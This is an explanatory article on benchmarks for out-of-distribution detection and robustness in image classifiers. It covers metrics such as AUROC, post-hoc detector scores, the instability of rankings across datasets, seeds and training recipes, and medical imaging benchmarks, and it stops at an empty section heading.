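# Benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection and robustness in medical imaging, driving and industrial control, and the problem of standardising them

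## What are distribution shift, out-of-distribution detection and robustness?

A machine-learning model learns from a fixed collection of examples, and its developers usually test it on further examples from the same collection. The data it receives in use can be different, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner, snow covers a road, or a pump develops a fault that nobody had recorded before. Distribution shift is any such difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later processes. Deep neural networks, the kind of model behind most image recognition, produce an answer for any input of the right format, and they often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

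The two defences against distribution shift are robustness and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Robustness is a model's ability to keep performing well on its task when the data shift. OOD detection means recognising unfamiliar inputs so that the system can refuse them or refer them to a person. Researchers measure both with benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a fixed scoring procedure.

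### A brain-scan classifier and three unfamiliar scans

In *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of benchmarks for medical imaging, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to classify brain MRI scans from the public OASIS-3 collection as cognitively normal or Alzheimer's disease. Their in-distribution (ID) data, meaning data of the kind the model learned from, comprise 944 scans of normal subjects and 288 of subjects with Alzheimer's disease.

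Suppose a scan comes from a new scanner. The subject still belongs to one of the two classes, so there is a right answer, but the scan's contrast, noise or resolution may differ from anything in the training set. This is called covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. Gutbrod and colleagues reproduced it by holding back every scan from one of the eight scanner models in the collection. Such scans are called covariate-shifted ID data.

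The next scan shows a brain damaged by a stroke. The classifier has only two labels, and neither describes the lesion. This is semantic shift, meaning that the input belongs to a class absent from training. The scan is also near-OOD because it closely resembles the training data, with the same organ and the same type of MRI sequence. The benchmark uses stroke lesions and large brain tumours as near-OOD cases.

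A heart scan sent to the classifier by mistake is far-OOD, meaning it is plainly unlike the training data. Any radiographer would spot the mistake, but the classifier will still return "normal" or "Alzheimer's disease".

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) define the two kinds of shift formally in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They divide the attributes of an image into semantic attributes $Y_S$, which determine its class, and covariate attributes $Y_C$, which can vary without changing the class. A semantic shift has occurred when $p_{test}(Y_S) \neq p_{train}(Y_S)$, and a covariate shift when $p_{test}(Y_C) \neq p_{train}(Y_C)$. In the running example, the disease is semantic and the scanner is covariate. Real test sets often differ from the training data in both (the heart scans differ in organ and in acquisition technique), and benchmark builders disagree over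 borderline cases such as a CT scan of the same patient.

The terms "near" and "far" are defined even more loosely. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a general-purpose benchmark for image classifiers, sorted its smaller datasets into the two groups by content. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, content gave no clear dividing line, so the sorting was based on how well existing detectors performed. Near-OOD can therefore mean either "similar to the training data" or "hard for existing detectors".

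### Why robustness and detection are separate

A system is robust if its answers stay correct when the inputs change, while detection means flagging those inputs. Scans from the new scanner can test robustness because each has a correct label to check the answer against. The heart scan can't, because no answer would be correct and the only useful response is to flag it.

A model can do well on one task and badly on the other. Take two invented models, each right on 90 of 100 familiar scans, and give both of them 100 scans from the new scanner and 100 stroke scans:

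| | Correct on new-scanner scans | Stroke scans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Model B | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

Model A is robust to the change of scanner but nearly useless for detecting unknown disease. Model B catches the strokes but misreads many ordinary patients' scans after the hospital changes its equipment. The two models would appear equally good if they were compared only on their accuracy on familiar scans.

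The two aims can also conflict, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the scans from the new scanner. Zhang and colleagues think it should not, because a blurred photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, and a detector that rejects it wastes whatever robustness the classifier has. Gutbrod and colleagues answer that catching subtle changes may matter more in medicine, where training data are scarce and robustness is hard to achieve. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car whose perception system was trained on daytime images. At night the objects are familiar, but the system would probably perform worse. The right choice seems to depend on whether the classifier still works on the shifted data, which nobody can tell from the detector alone.

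Error detection, a third task, is easy to confuse with these two. It means predicting whether a classifier is wrong about a particular input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) separated it from OOD detection in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. If the brain classifier misreads an ordinary Alzheimer's scan from a familiar scanner, it has made an error on ID data, so an OOD detector should not flag the scan.

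### How a detector works, and how AUROC scores it

An OOD detector first computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs. (Some papers reverse the sign.) It then compares the score with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x) \geq \lambda \\ \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

Developers commonly set $\lambda$ so that 95% of ID inputs pass. If OOD is the positive class, a flagged stroke scan is a true positive, an unflagged stroke scan is a false negative, and a flagged ordinary scan is a false positive, or false alarm. The true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ID inputs that it flags.

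Suppose three ordinary scans score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three stroke scans score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches two of the three strokes and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three strokes, still with one false alarm. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm but still misses one stroke. Each threshold gives a different pair of detection and false-alarm rates, so a single pair is little evidence of how well the score separates strokes from ordinary scans.

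AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, gets round this. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves through all its values. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input, which one can find by counting pairs:

| Is the OOD score higher? | ID 0.1 | ID 0.3 | ID 0.6 |
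|---|---|---|---|
| OOD 0.4 | yes | yes | no |
| OOD 0.7 | yes | yes | yes |
| OOD 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half. Papers usually report this as 89 or 89%. Random scores give 50 and perfect separation gives 100. A value below 50 means the detector tends to score unfamiliar inputs as more normal than the normal ones, and such values occur in published tables.

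AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so confidence can score well on it even when it is badly misleading as a probability of being right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so using confidence as the score separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90. Because AUROC measures only ordering, it does not supply the threshold a hospital has to pick.

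Two other common metrics are FPR95 and AUPRC, which some papers write as AUPR. FPR95 is the error rate on one group when the threshold classifies 95% of the other group correctly, and benchmarks differ on which group the 95% applies to. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of inputs marked positive that are positive, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. AUPRC depends on how rare the positive class is.

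### Post-hoc scores from the model's outputs

The choice of $S(x)$ is where detectors differ. Post-hoc detectors work on a classifier that somebody has already trained, and leave it unchanged. What they can use follows from how such a classifier is built. Its layers turn the image into a long list of numbers, the features. The last layer turns the features into one raw number per class, the logit $z_k$ for class $k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

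$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the oldest of the common scores, the maximum softmax probability. An input is suspicious when even its most likely class has a low probability, so $S(x) = -\max_k p_k$. The score takes almost no computation. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), it was still a difficult baseline for newer methods to beat.

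The energy score replaces the largest probability with a smooth summary of all the logits:

$$S(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

Here $T$ is a constant called the temperature, which can be set to 1. An example with two classes shows how energy differs from softmax. Logits of 2 and 1 give a maximum probability of 0.73, and so do logits of 10 and 9, because softmax depends only on the gap between them. The energies are −2.3 and −10.3. The first input is more suspicious by this measure because the network responded to it only weakly. Wang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to produce features of smaller magnitude, and they attribute the good results of energy and a similar score, the maximum logit, in their tests to this.

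### Post-hoc scores from the model's features

Other detectors look at the features, usually those of the second-to-last layer. Write $\phi(x)$ for that list of numbers. The Mahalanobis score measures how far $\phi(x)$ lies from the nearest class average:

$$S(x) = \min_c \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The mean $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and the shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ come from the training data. The covariance matrix describes how widely the features spread in each direction, and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales distance relative to that spread. If the training features have a variance of 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, a deviation of 2 adds $4/4 = 1$ to the score along the first axis and $4/0.25 = 16$ along the second.

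Nearest-neighbour detection makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It scales all feature vectors to length one and takes the distance from the new input to its $k$-th closest training example:

$$S(x) = \lVert \tilde\phi(x) - \tilde\phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

The tilde marks the scaled vectors, and $x_{(k)}$ is that $k$-th neighbour. The drawback is that the detector has to keep the training features in memory and search them for every new input.

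The residual score rests on the observation that training features mostly vary along a few directions. Principal component analysis finds those main directions, which form the columns of a matrix $W$. Anything the main directions cannot account for is the residual:

$$S(x) = \lVert (\phi(x) - \mu) - WW^\top(\phi(x) - \mu) \rVert^2$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean. If the training features lay almost entirely along the horizontal axis of a plane, an input 3 units along that axis and 4 units off it would have a residual of 4 and a score of 16. ViM, a hybrid method, converts the residual into an extra "virtual" logit and computes an energy score together with the real ones, so it uses features and outputs.

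It matters which part of the network a detector reads, because the last layer keeps what helps to tell the known classes apart and can lose the rest. In the brain-scan benchmark, Gutbrod and colleagues found that the classifier's outputs for its "normal" class were almost the same on stroke scans as on ID scans. Averaged over the benchmark's near-OOD datasets, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 53.5, hardly better than chance, while the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 96.2. This is only one benchmark, and output-based scores often do better on everyday photographs.

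The depth of a layer also matters, because early layers respond to edges and textures and later ones to features relevant to the task. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) therefore joins features from several layers into one vector. It then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance inside the main subspace of these combined features by the residual outside it.

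### Post-hoc methods against methods that need training

Post-hoc detection is appealing in practice because it cannot reduce the classifier's accuracy, provided the detector only adds a flag. But accuracy is a poor guide to how well OOD inputs are detected. Zhang and colleagues attached about 20 post-hoc scores to the same classifiers of small photographs. The classifiers were right on 95% of ID test images whichever score was used, while the average near-OOD AUROC ranged from 54 to 91 depending on the score.

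Many post-hoc scores have settings to tune, and some methods need OOD examples to tune them. One version of the Mahalanobis detector computes a distance at every layer and learns how to weight these distances from a validation set that contains OOD data. Krumpl and colleagues showed that the learned weights change a great deal with the choice of validation set, which is a problem for anyone who cannot predict which OOD inputs the detector will encounter.

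Other methods instead change how the network is trained. Some add a second task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, while others limit the size of the logits to make the network less overconfident. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it is given stand-in examples of unfamiliar data. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, most training methods reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, but one reduced the accuracy of a 200-class classifier from 86% to 68%.

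Outlier exposure does very well on small benchmarks but worse than ordinary training on larger ones. With ten classes of small photographs as ID data, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 98.6, against 93.4 for ordinary training with the same softmax score. On their larger benchmarks, the better version of outlier exposure scored 78.9, against 82.7 for ordinary training. They suggest that the stand-in outliers used in training overlapped with the test data on the small benchmarks, whereas no convenient collection covers everything that might differ from a large dataset. If they are right, outlier exposure did well on the small benchmarks partly because the models had trained on examples similar to the test data.

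### Sensor time series

In industrial monitoring, a plant usually has months of temperature, pressure and flow readings from normal operation but few or no examples of faults. There may be no classes to predict, and so no logits to use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe methods that learn a boundary around ID data from that data alone. A common choice is the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on normal data, it tends to reconstruct normal data well and other data badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the score. For time series, the input is typically a sliding window, such as the last minute of readings, because each reading can look normal on its own even when the sequence is abnormal. These methods need fault-free training data. If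 an unnoticed fault persists through the training period, the model learns it as normal.

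## How are general-purpose benchmarks built, and how stable are their rankings?

There are dozens of out-of-distribution detectors, and general-purpose benchmarks compare them by scoring them on the same everyday photographs. Later benchmarks for specific fields copied much of this design. Rankings differ between general-purpose benchmarks, and a detector that comes first in one can come fifteenth in another.

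### Why researchers wanted a shared benchmark

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Some researchers had tuned their detectors on the OOD images they later used for testing. Others had tested on resized photographs whose obvious resizing artefacts made detection trivial. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) add in *OpenOOD* that some researchers reported results only on datasets where their own method did well, and that even image preprocessing differed from paper to paper.

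Their answer was a single codebase with 35 methods and nine benchmarks. Four of the nine come from open-set recognition, a neighbouring field that splits one dataset by class. The classifier might learn six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the other four then count as unknown. Another four benchmarks keep a whole dataset as ID data and take the OOD data from other datasets. (The ninth uses photographs of manufactured products with defects.)

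Using one whole dataset as in-distribution and another as out-of-distribution became the usual approach. It lets researchers test detectors on ordinary classifiers with their full set of classes, and it scales to large problems. But two datasets usually differ in more than their classes. If one contains sharp photographs and the other blurry ones, a detector can score well by responding to the blur.

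### How OpenOOD v1.5 tests a detector

In the CIFAR-10 benchmark of OpenOOD v1.5, the classifier learns from 50,000 photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks. Another 9,000 photographs serve as ID test data. The near-OOD data are photographs of other objects, from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The far-OOD data are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenes because they showed one of the ten classes.

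The benchmark supplies a separate validation set for tuning the detectors, with 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images from 20 classes that do not occur in the test. The software tries each setting and runs the test with the one that has the best AUROC on the validation set. On ImageNet the separation is weaker because the OOD validation images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far-OOD test sets.

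Methods that train on stand-in outliers receive a separate training set whose classes do not overlap with the test classes. The 2022 version did not prevent this overlap. According to Zhang and colleagues, the overlap had turned detection into ordinary classification, because the network had already been trained on the "unknown" classes with correct labels.

The main score is the AUROC, averaged separately over the near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. AUPRC and FPR95 are available online, but the definition of FPR95 varies even within this family of benchmarks. Yang and colleagues treat ID images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted as ID when the detector accepts 95% of ID images. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged as OOD when the detector flags 95% of OOD images. The AUROC is the same under both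 conventions.

The published scores for the smaller datasets are averages over three separately trained classifiers. The ImageNet scores come from one pretrained network per architecture, because training on ImageNet repeatedly would take a lot of compute. Anyone can submit a new method to a public leaderboard.

OpenMIBOOD, the medical benchmark that includes brain scans, follows the same design as OpenOOD v1.5. Researchers also still use version 1.5 for photographs, though they have added harder test sets and more varied classifiers to it.

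### ImageNet-C and WILDS: testing robustness

ImageNet-C is a robustness benchmark made by applying 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur, to ImageNet test photographs at five levels of severity. Each photograph keeps its content and label, so any drop in accuracy is due to the corruption. But synthetic blur may poorly imitate how images change when a hospital replaces its scanner.

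WILDS, a collection of datasets from 2021, uses distribution shifts that occurred in practice. It keeps the task fixed and separates the data by origin. In one dataset, a model learns to recognise tumour tissue on slides from several hospitals, and the test slides come from a hospital not included in the training data. Other datasets separate wildlife photographs by camera location, or satellite images by year. The shifts are more realistic than those in ImageNet-C, but drops in performance are harder to explain because two hospitals can differ in staining, scanners and patients at once.

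Zhang and colleagues combined robustness and detection in what they call the full-spectrum setting. They expanded the ordinary ImageNet test set with 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, the restyled images of ImageNet-R and a newly collected test set, ImageNet-V2. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified 76.2% of the ordinary images correctly and 54.4% of the mixture. The mixture includes the ordinary images, so accuracy on the shifted images alone must be below 54.4%. The best of six data augmentation methods, which alter the training images to make them more varied, raised accuracy on the mixture only to 57.8%. ResNet-50 is an old design, and large pretrained models such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, are considerably more robust to covariate shift.

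Detection also got worse, with near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet falling by more than ten points for most detectors, because they tended to flag the shifted images as OOD too. Whether that should count as a mistake is disputed. The best combination of augmentation and detector had an AUROC of 69.7.

### Familiar objects in the OOD data

An OOD test set is only useful if its images are OOD, which is hard to guarantee when ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A photograph of a plant outside those classes may also show an insect that belongs to one of them. In 2023 Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein reported in *In or Out?* that in some common OOD test sets for ImageNet, more than half of the images contained an object from an ImageNet class.

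Contamination on this scale makes the scores nearly meaningless. Suppose half the images in an OOD set show ID objects. A perfect detector would rank every true OOD image above every ID test image, but it would do no better than chance on the mislabelled half, so its AUROC would be $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. A worse detector that responds to the style of the photographs could score higher.

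Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore assembled NINCO, a set of 5,879 hand-selected images. Zhang and colleagues adopted it as near-OOD data in OpenOOD v1.5 and dropped ImageNet-O, which the 2022 version had included. ImageNet-O's creators had picked images that fooled a ResNet-50 detector that used the maximum softmax score, so the set is biased against that detector.

Some test sets are too easy. Yang and colleagues noted in 2022 that scores on some benchmarks exceeded 99%, and that nobody learns much from an improvement from 99.2% to 99.4%. The ImageNet-X benchmarks of 2025 were built in response to this saturation. They take both ID and OOD classes from ImageNet, choosing classes that are close in meaning, and companion sets add covariate shift. Far-OOD detection on ImageNet is also approaching the ceiling, with a best AUROC of about 96 in v1.5, but near-OOD detection has much more room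 to improve, with a best of 82.

### Detectors change places between datasets

The following AUROCs from OpenOOD v1.5 show how much the ranking of methods depends on the data. ASH is a post-hoc method that removes a large share of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest before computing a score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
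| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

Among the post-hoc detectors, nearest neighbour ranks first of 20 on the CIFAR-10 near-OOD data but 15th of 19 on the ImageNet near-OOD data. ASH ranks 16th on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet.

The choice of OOD data can change a ranking even when the ID data stay the same. In the 2022 version of OpenOOD, nearest neighbour led the ImageNet near-OOD table with an AUROC of 80.8. The near-OOD group then included iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which are classed as far-OOD in v1.5. The newer near-OOD test is harder and other methods do better on it, though the nearest-neighbour detector may well be no worse than before.

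Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, had already found this kind of inconsistency with far fewer methods. They paired three ID datasets with seven OOD datasets and excluded combinations with overlapping classes, leaving 16 pairs. They compared four methods on these pairs: maximum softmax probability, ODIN (which softens the softmax probabilities and slightly perturbs the input), the Mahalanobis score, and their own distance method. No method beat any other on all 16 pairs.

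The amount of training data could also reverse the rankings. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs when the classifiers had all the training data, but on only three when they had a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. Averaging over more datasets would not show which method is better, because the average changes with the size of the training set.

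Tajwar and colleagues also constructed two toy problems in two dimensions to show that careful engineering would not remove the inconsistency. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the two classes. A softmax classifier is most confident far from its boundary, so its AUROC is 0, while the distance to the nearest training point separates the groups perfectly. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray training points. Softmax then has an AUROC of 100, while the distance score has an AUROC of 32.5. Each score depends on an assumption about where unfamiliar inputs will lie, so a detector does well on a benchmark when its assumption happens to fit the OOD data. They concluded that the general problem is too broad and that researchers should look for narrower ones.

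### What a different random seed can do

Even with the datasets fixed, a detector's score can depend on details that most papers do not mention. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights, among other things. Accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, but when the OOD data were house numbers, the AUROC of nearest-neighbour detection differed by 50 points between the best and worst seeds. Depending on the seed, it ranked anywhere from first to last among seven detectors.

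Differences between published methods are much smaller. In the 2022 OpenOOD results, the gap between the best and second-best detectors was at most 2.5 points on each of the eight tests Szyc and colleagues examined, and below one point on six of them.

Other details had large effects too:

- Three public versions of ResNet for CIFAR-10, all with an accuracy of 93–95%, gave the maximum logit AUROCs of 70, 80 and 89 on house numbers.
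- Training with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, left maximum softmax probability with an AUROC of 89 on house numbers and reduced the energy score to 29, far worse than guessing.
- Drawing a different random sample of 10,000 OOD images from the same collection changed the results by only about one point.

Szyc and colleagues suggest that the classifier only has to find a boundary between classes, and that many different arrangements of the features allow this. Detectors that work on the features have to model the arrangement itself, and here they had 5,000 examples per class in about 2,000 dimensions. This would explain why scores based on logits were steadier on photographs, where maximum softmax probability varied by only three points across the ten seeds. The explanation fits less well with their experiment on news articles, where maximum softmax probability varied by 36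 points and nearest neighbour by 15.

The instability probably depends on how the classifier is trained. Zhang and colleagues, who used a smaller network and a different training schedule, trained their CIFAR-10 classifiers three times and report standard deviations of 0.2 points or less for nearest-neighbour detection. Szyc and colleagues found 15 points with house numbers as OOD data and 8 with CIFAR-100. Three runs are few, but a difference this large is unlikely to be luck. Some of the rankings in the 2023 study were also stable. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, energy, maximum logit and maximum softmax probability took the first three places in the same order for all ten seeds.

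### Training recipes and architecture

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the largest study of how training affects detection. It tests 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The eight OOD test sets range from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

Earlier studies had found that more accurate classifiers are also better at detection. Krumpl and colleagues found that detection improved with accuracy at first, then declined. Up to the 76.2% accuracy of the original ResNet-50, accuracy and AUROC rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.38 (on a scale from −1 to 1). Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08. The less accurate models were mostly trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a classifier.

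A correlation of −0.08 is very weak, and it would be wrong to conclude that accuracy as such harms detection. Individual recipes matter much more, as these averages over all detectors and test sets from the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* show:

| Training recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 89.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
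| timm A2 | 79.9 | 86.7 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 |

AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of the same image, improved both accuracy and OOD detection. The TorchVision 2 training recipe, which combines MixUp, CutMix (pasting part of one image into another) and further regularisation, produced the most accurate of the 56 models but one of the worst for detection. Krumpl and colleagues found that such recipes compress the features into a smaller space, where ID and OOD images overlap more. A team that updates its classifier to gain a few more points of accuracy could therefore make its detector much worse without noticing.

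The category of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of detector alone explained only 7%. The particular pairing of detector and model explained another 21%, so a detector can be excellent on one model and poor on another. SCALE, which rescales activations, had the best average rank, but its results varied a lot between models. Methods that rely on distances or feature statistics tended to be steadier.

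Accuracy and OOD detection are linked partly because some detectors give misclassified ID images similar scores to OOD images. Maximum softmax probability separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an average AUROC of 91, but from misclassified ID images with an average of only 68. For nearest neighbour, the figures were 89 and 84. A more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer ID images, so the AUROC of maximum softmax probability can rise even if the classifier is no better at recognising unfamiliar objects.

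All 56 models share one architecture, and changing the architecture reorders the detectors again. Zhang and colleagues tried two vision transformers, a newer type of network, which were about five points more accurate than ResNet-50 but no better at detection overall. ASH and ReAct, the two best post-hoc methods on ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while a variant of the Mahalanobis score did better. This may be because most post-hoc methods were designed for convolutional networks.

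Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They trained a convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on four small-image datasets. Their metrics track how many errors remain as a system accepts inputs in order of confidence. They reported groups of detectors whose results did not differ significantly in a statistical test, rather than a single winner.

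On the convolutional network, energy and maximum logit were in the top group when the OOD data were close to the ID data. When the OOD data were farther away, methods that measure the distance to a class average or the decision boundary did better. On the transformer, the most consistent methods were GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, and a reconstruction error based on a nonlinear form of principal component analysis. GradNorm had been one of the worst detectors on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD v1.5, with a near-OOD AUROC of 55.

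Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to the shape of the features. In their convolutional networks, the images of a class cluster tightly around the class average, which makes distance to that average informative. The transformer's clusters are looser. However, only the transformer had been pretrained on a large dataset, so the study does not separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

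These findings are a reason to distrust any single ranking, but they also support the use of shared benchmarks. Krumpl and colleagues could compare 56 models only because OpenOOD gave them 21 detectors in one framework with common tuning rules. Shared code also makes mistakes easier to find. GRAM, a 2020 detector that uses statistics from many layers, came 16th of 19 on near-OOD data for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. In the 2026 study, it was among the best and most consistent detectors. Krumpl and colleagues used a modified copy of OpenOOD with a version of GRAM that is closer to the original method. Their test sets were also different, so the code may be only part of the reason.

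## How are medical imaging models tested?

A chest X-ray classifier may well receive a side view, a child's chest or a disease missing from its training data, but it will probably never receive a photograph of a truck. Medical researchers have therefore built benchmarks around inputs that turn up in hospitals. Detectors usually reject the wrong kind of image well but do much worse on unfamiliar diseases. Some of the best published scores probably reflect differences between scanners more than differences between diseases.

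### The first medical benchmarks

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sorts unsuitable inputs into three kinds. The first is images unrelated to the task, such as a wrist X-ray sent to a chest classifier. The second is images that show the right body part but are badly prepared, for example blurred or taken from the wrong side. The third is good images of a disease that the training data did not cover. These correspond roughly to far-OOD data, covariate shift and near-OOD data.

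Cao and colleagues tested detectors on frontal chest X-rays, side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and slides of lymph node tissue. The classifier for frontal X-rays learned 10 of the 14 findings in a public collection, and the other four (enlarged heart, nodule, mass and collapsed lung) served as unseen diseases. Every detector could learn from some out-of-distribution examples but was tested on other kinds. Cao and colleagues drew three of the 14 groups of irrelevant images for tuning and tested on the other 11. This is stricter than tuning and testing on two halves of the same dataset, which they call a common but overly optimistic practice.

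In the X-ray and retinal tests, many methods could detect irrelevant and badly prepared images. No method was significantly more accurate than guessing at detecting unseen chest diseases in either X-ray view. The best method on average was a simple binary classifier trained on the network's features to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

Gutbrod and colleagues object that the benchmark's everyday photographs have little relevance to medicine and that most of its tests relied on a single OOD dataset. The benchmark also had no unseen-disease test for tissue slides, because Cao and colleagues found no suitable data.

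The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge, first held in 2020, does not use disease classes. Competitors train detectors on brain MRI scans of healthy adults and on CT scans of patients over 50 referred for a colonoscopy. For the test, the organisers corrupt, alter or erase parts of other scans, and add some scans with real medical conditions. They keep the test scans secret and run the competitors' software themselves, so nobody can tune a detector on the test data.

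Because the position of an artificial alteration is known, testers can score whether a detector finds the right place as well as the right scan. But the alteration may be much easier or harder to spot than a real lesion. Performance varied widely between types of anomaly, and Gutbrod and colleagues concluded that no entry was robust enough for immediate clinical use.

### How OpenMIBOOD is built

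OpenMIBOOD (2025) combines 14 datasets into three benchmarks, each with its own classifier:

| | Tumour slides (MIDOG) | Keyhole surgery (PhaKIR) | Brain MRI (OASIS-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | Dividing cell, lookalike, other tissue | Six surgical instruments, or none | Normal, Alzheimer's disease |
| Covariate-shifted ID | Same cancer, two other scanners | Medium smoke, heavy smoke | Another MRI sequence, held-back scanner |
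| Near-OOD | Six other tumour types, from humans and dogs | Other instruments in gallbladder, bowel and robotic kidney surgery | Strokes, large tumours, CT scans |
| Far-OOD | Cervical cells, needle samples from breasts | Bowel polyps, eye surgery | Heart MRI, abdominal MRI |

The tumour images come from a dataset made for finding dividing cells on whole slides. To adapt it for classification, Gutbrod and colleagues cut out a 50-by-50-pixel square around every marked cell. For the third class, they moved each square 100 pixels to the right and discarded any that overlapped a marked cell. The surgical frames come from six videos of gallbladder removals at one hospital, and the smoke comes from instruments that seal tissue with heat.

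Some data preparation was meant to stop detectors from exploiting irrelevant differences. Most videos in one near-OOD dataset have a black rim around the picture, so the researchers cropped it. They also removed brain scans in which the stroke or tumour lay outside the central region that the classifier receives. Otherwise, the benchmark would have counted some scans as OOD because of a lesion that was not in the classifier's input.

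Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc detectors and ranked them by near-OOD AUROC, because an unrecognised disease can lead directly to a misdiagnosis. They tuned the detectors on held-back portions of the near-OOD datasets, although a hospital would rarely have examples of the diseases it doesn't expect. This is more generous than OpenOOD v1.5, where the tuning images for small photographs come from separate classes.

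### Near-OOD results

These are the near-OOD AUROCs of the four best detectors and three others:

| Detector | Tumour slides | Keyhole surgery | Brain MRI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Residual | 65.8 | 77.0 | 96.7 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 |
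| Maximum softmax probability | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

The winner is the version of the Mahalanobis detector that uses every layer. Its lead is largest on the tumour slides, where none of the other 23 detectors exceeded 66. Detectors that use only the classifier's outputs averaged 56 on tumours, 49 on surgery and 52 on brains, so most of them were close to guessing. (The order is very different on ImageNet.)

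The winning method also had a tuning advantage, because it learned its layer weights from OOD examples that came from the datasets used in the test. Most other methods used the same examples only to choose one or two settings, if any.

The ranking is also based on only one trained classifier per benchmark. On photographs, scores can change a lot with the random seed, so small gaps in this table are weak evidence of a real difference between detectors. The gap between output-based and feature-based detectors on brain scans averages about 40 points, which is probably too large to be due to chance variation in training.

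### When the scanner gives the answer away

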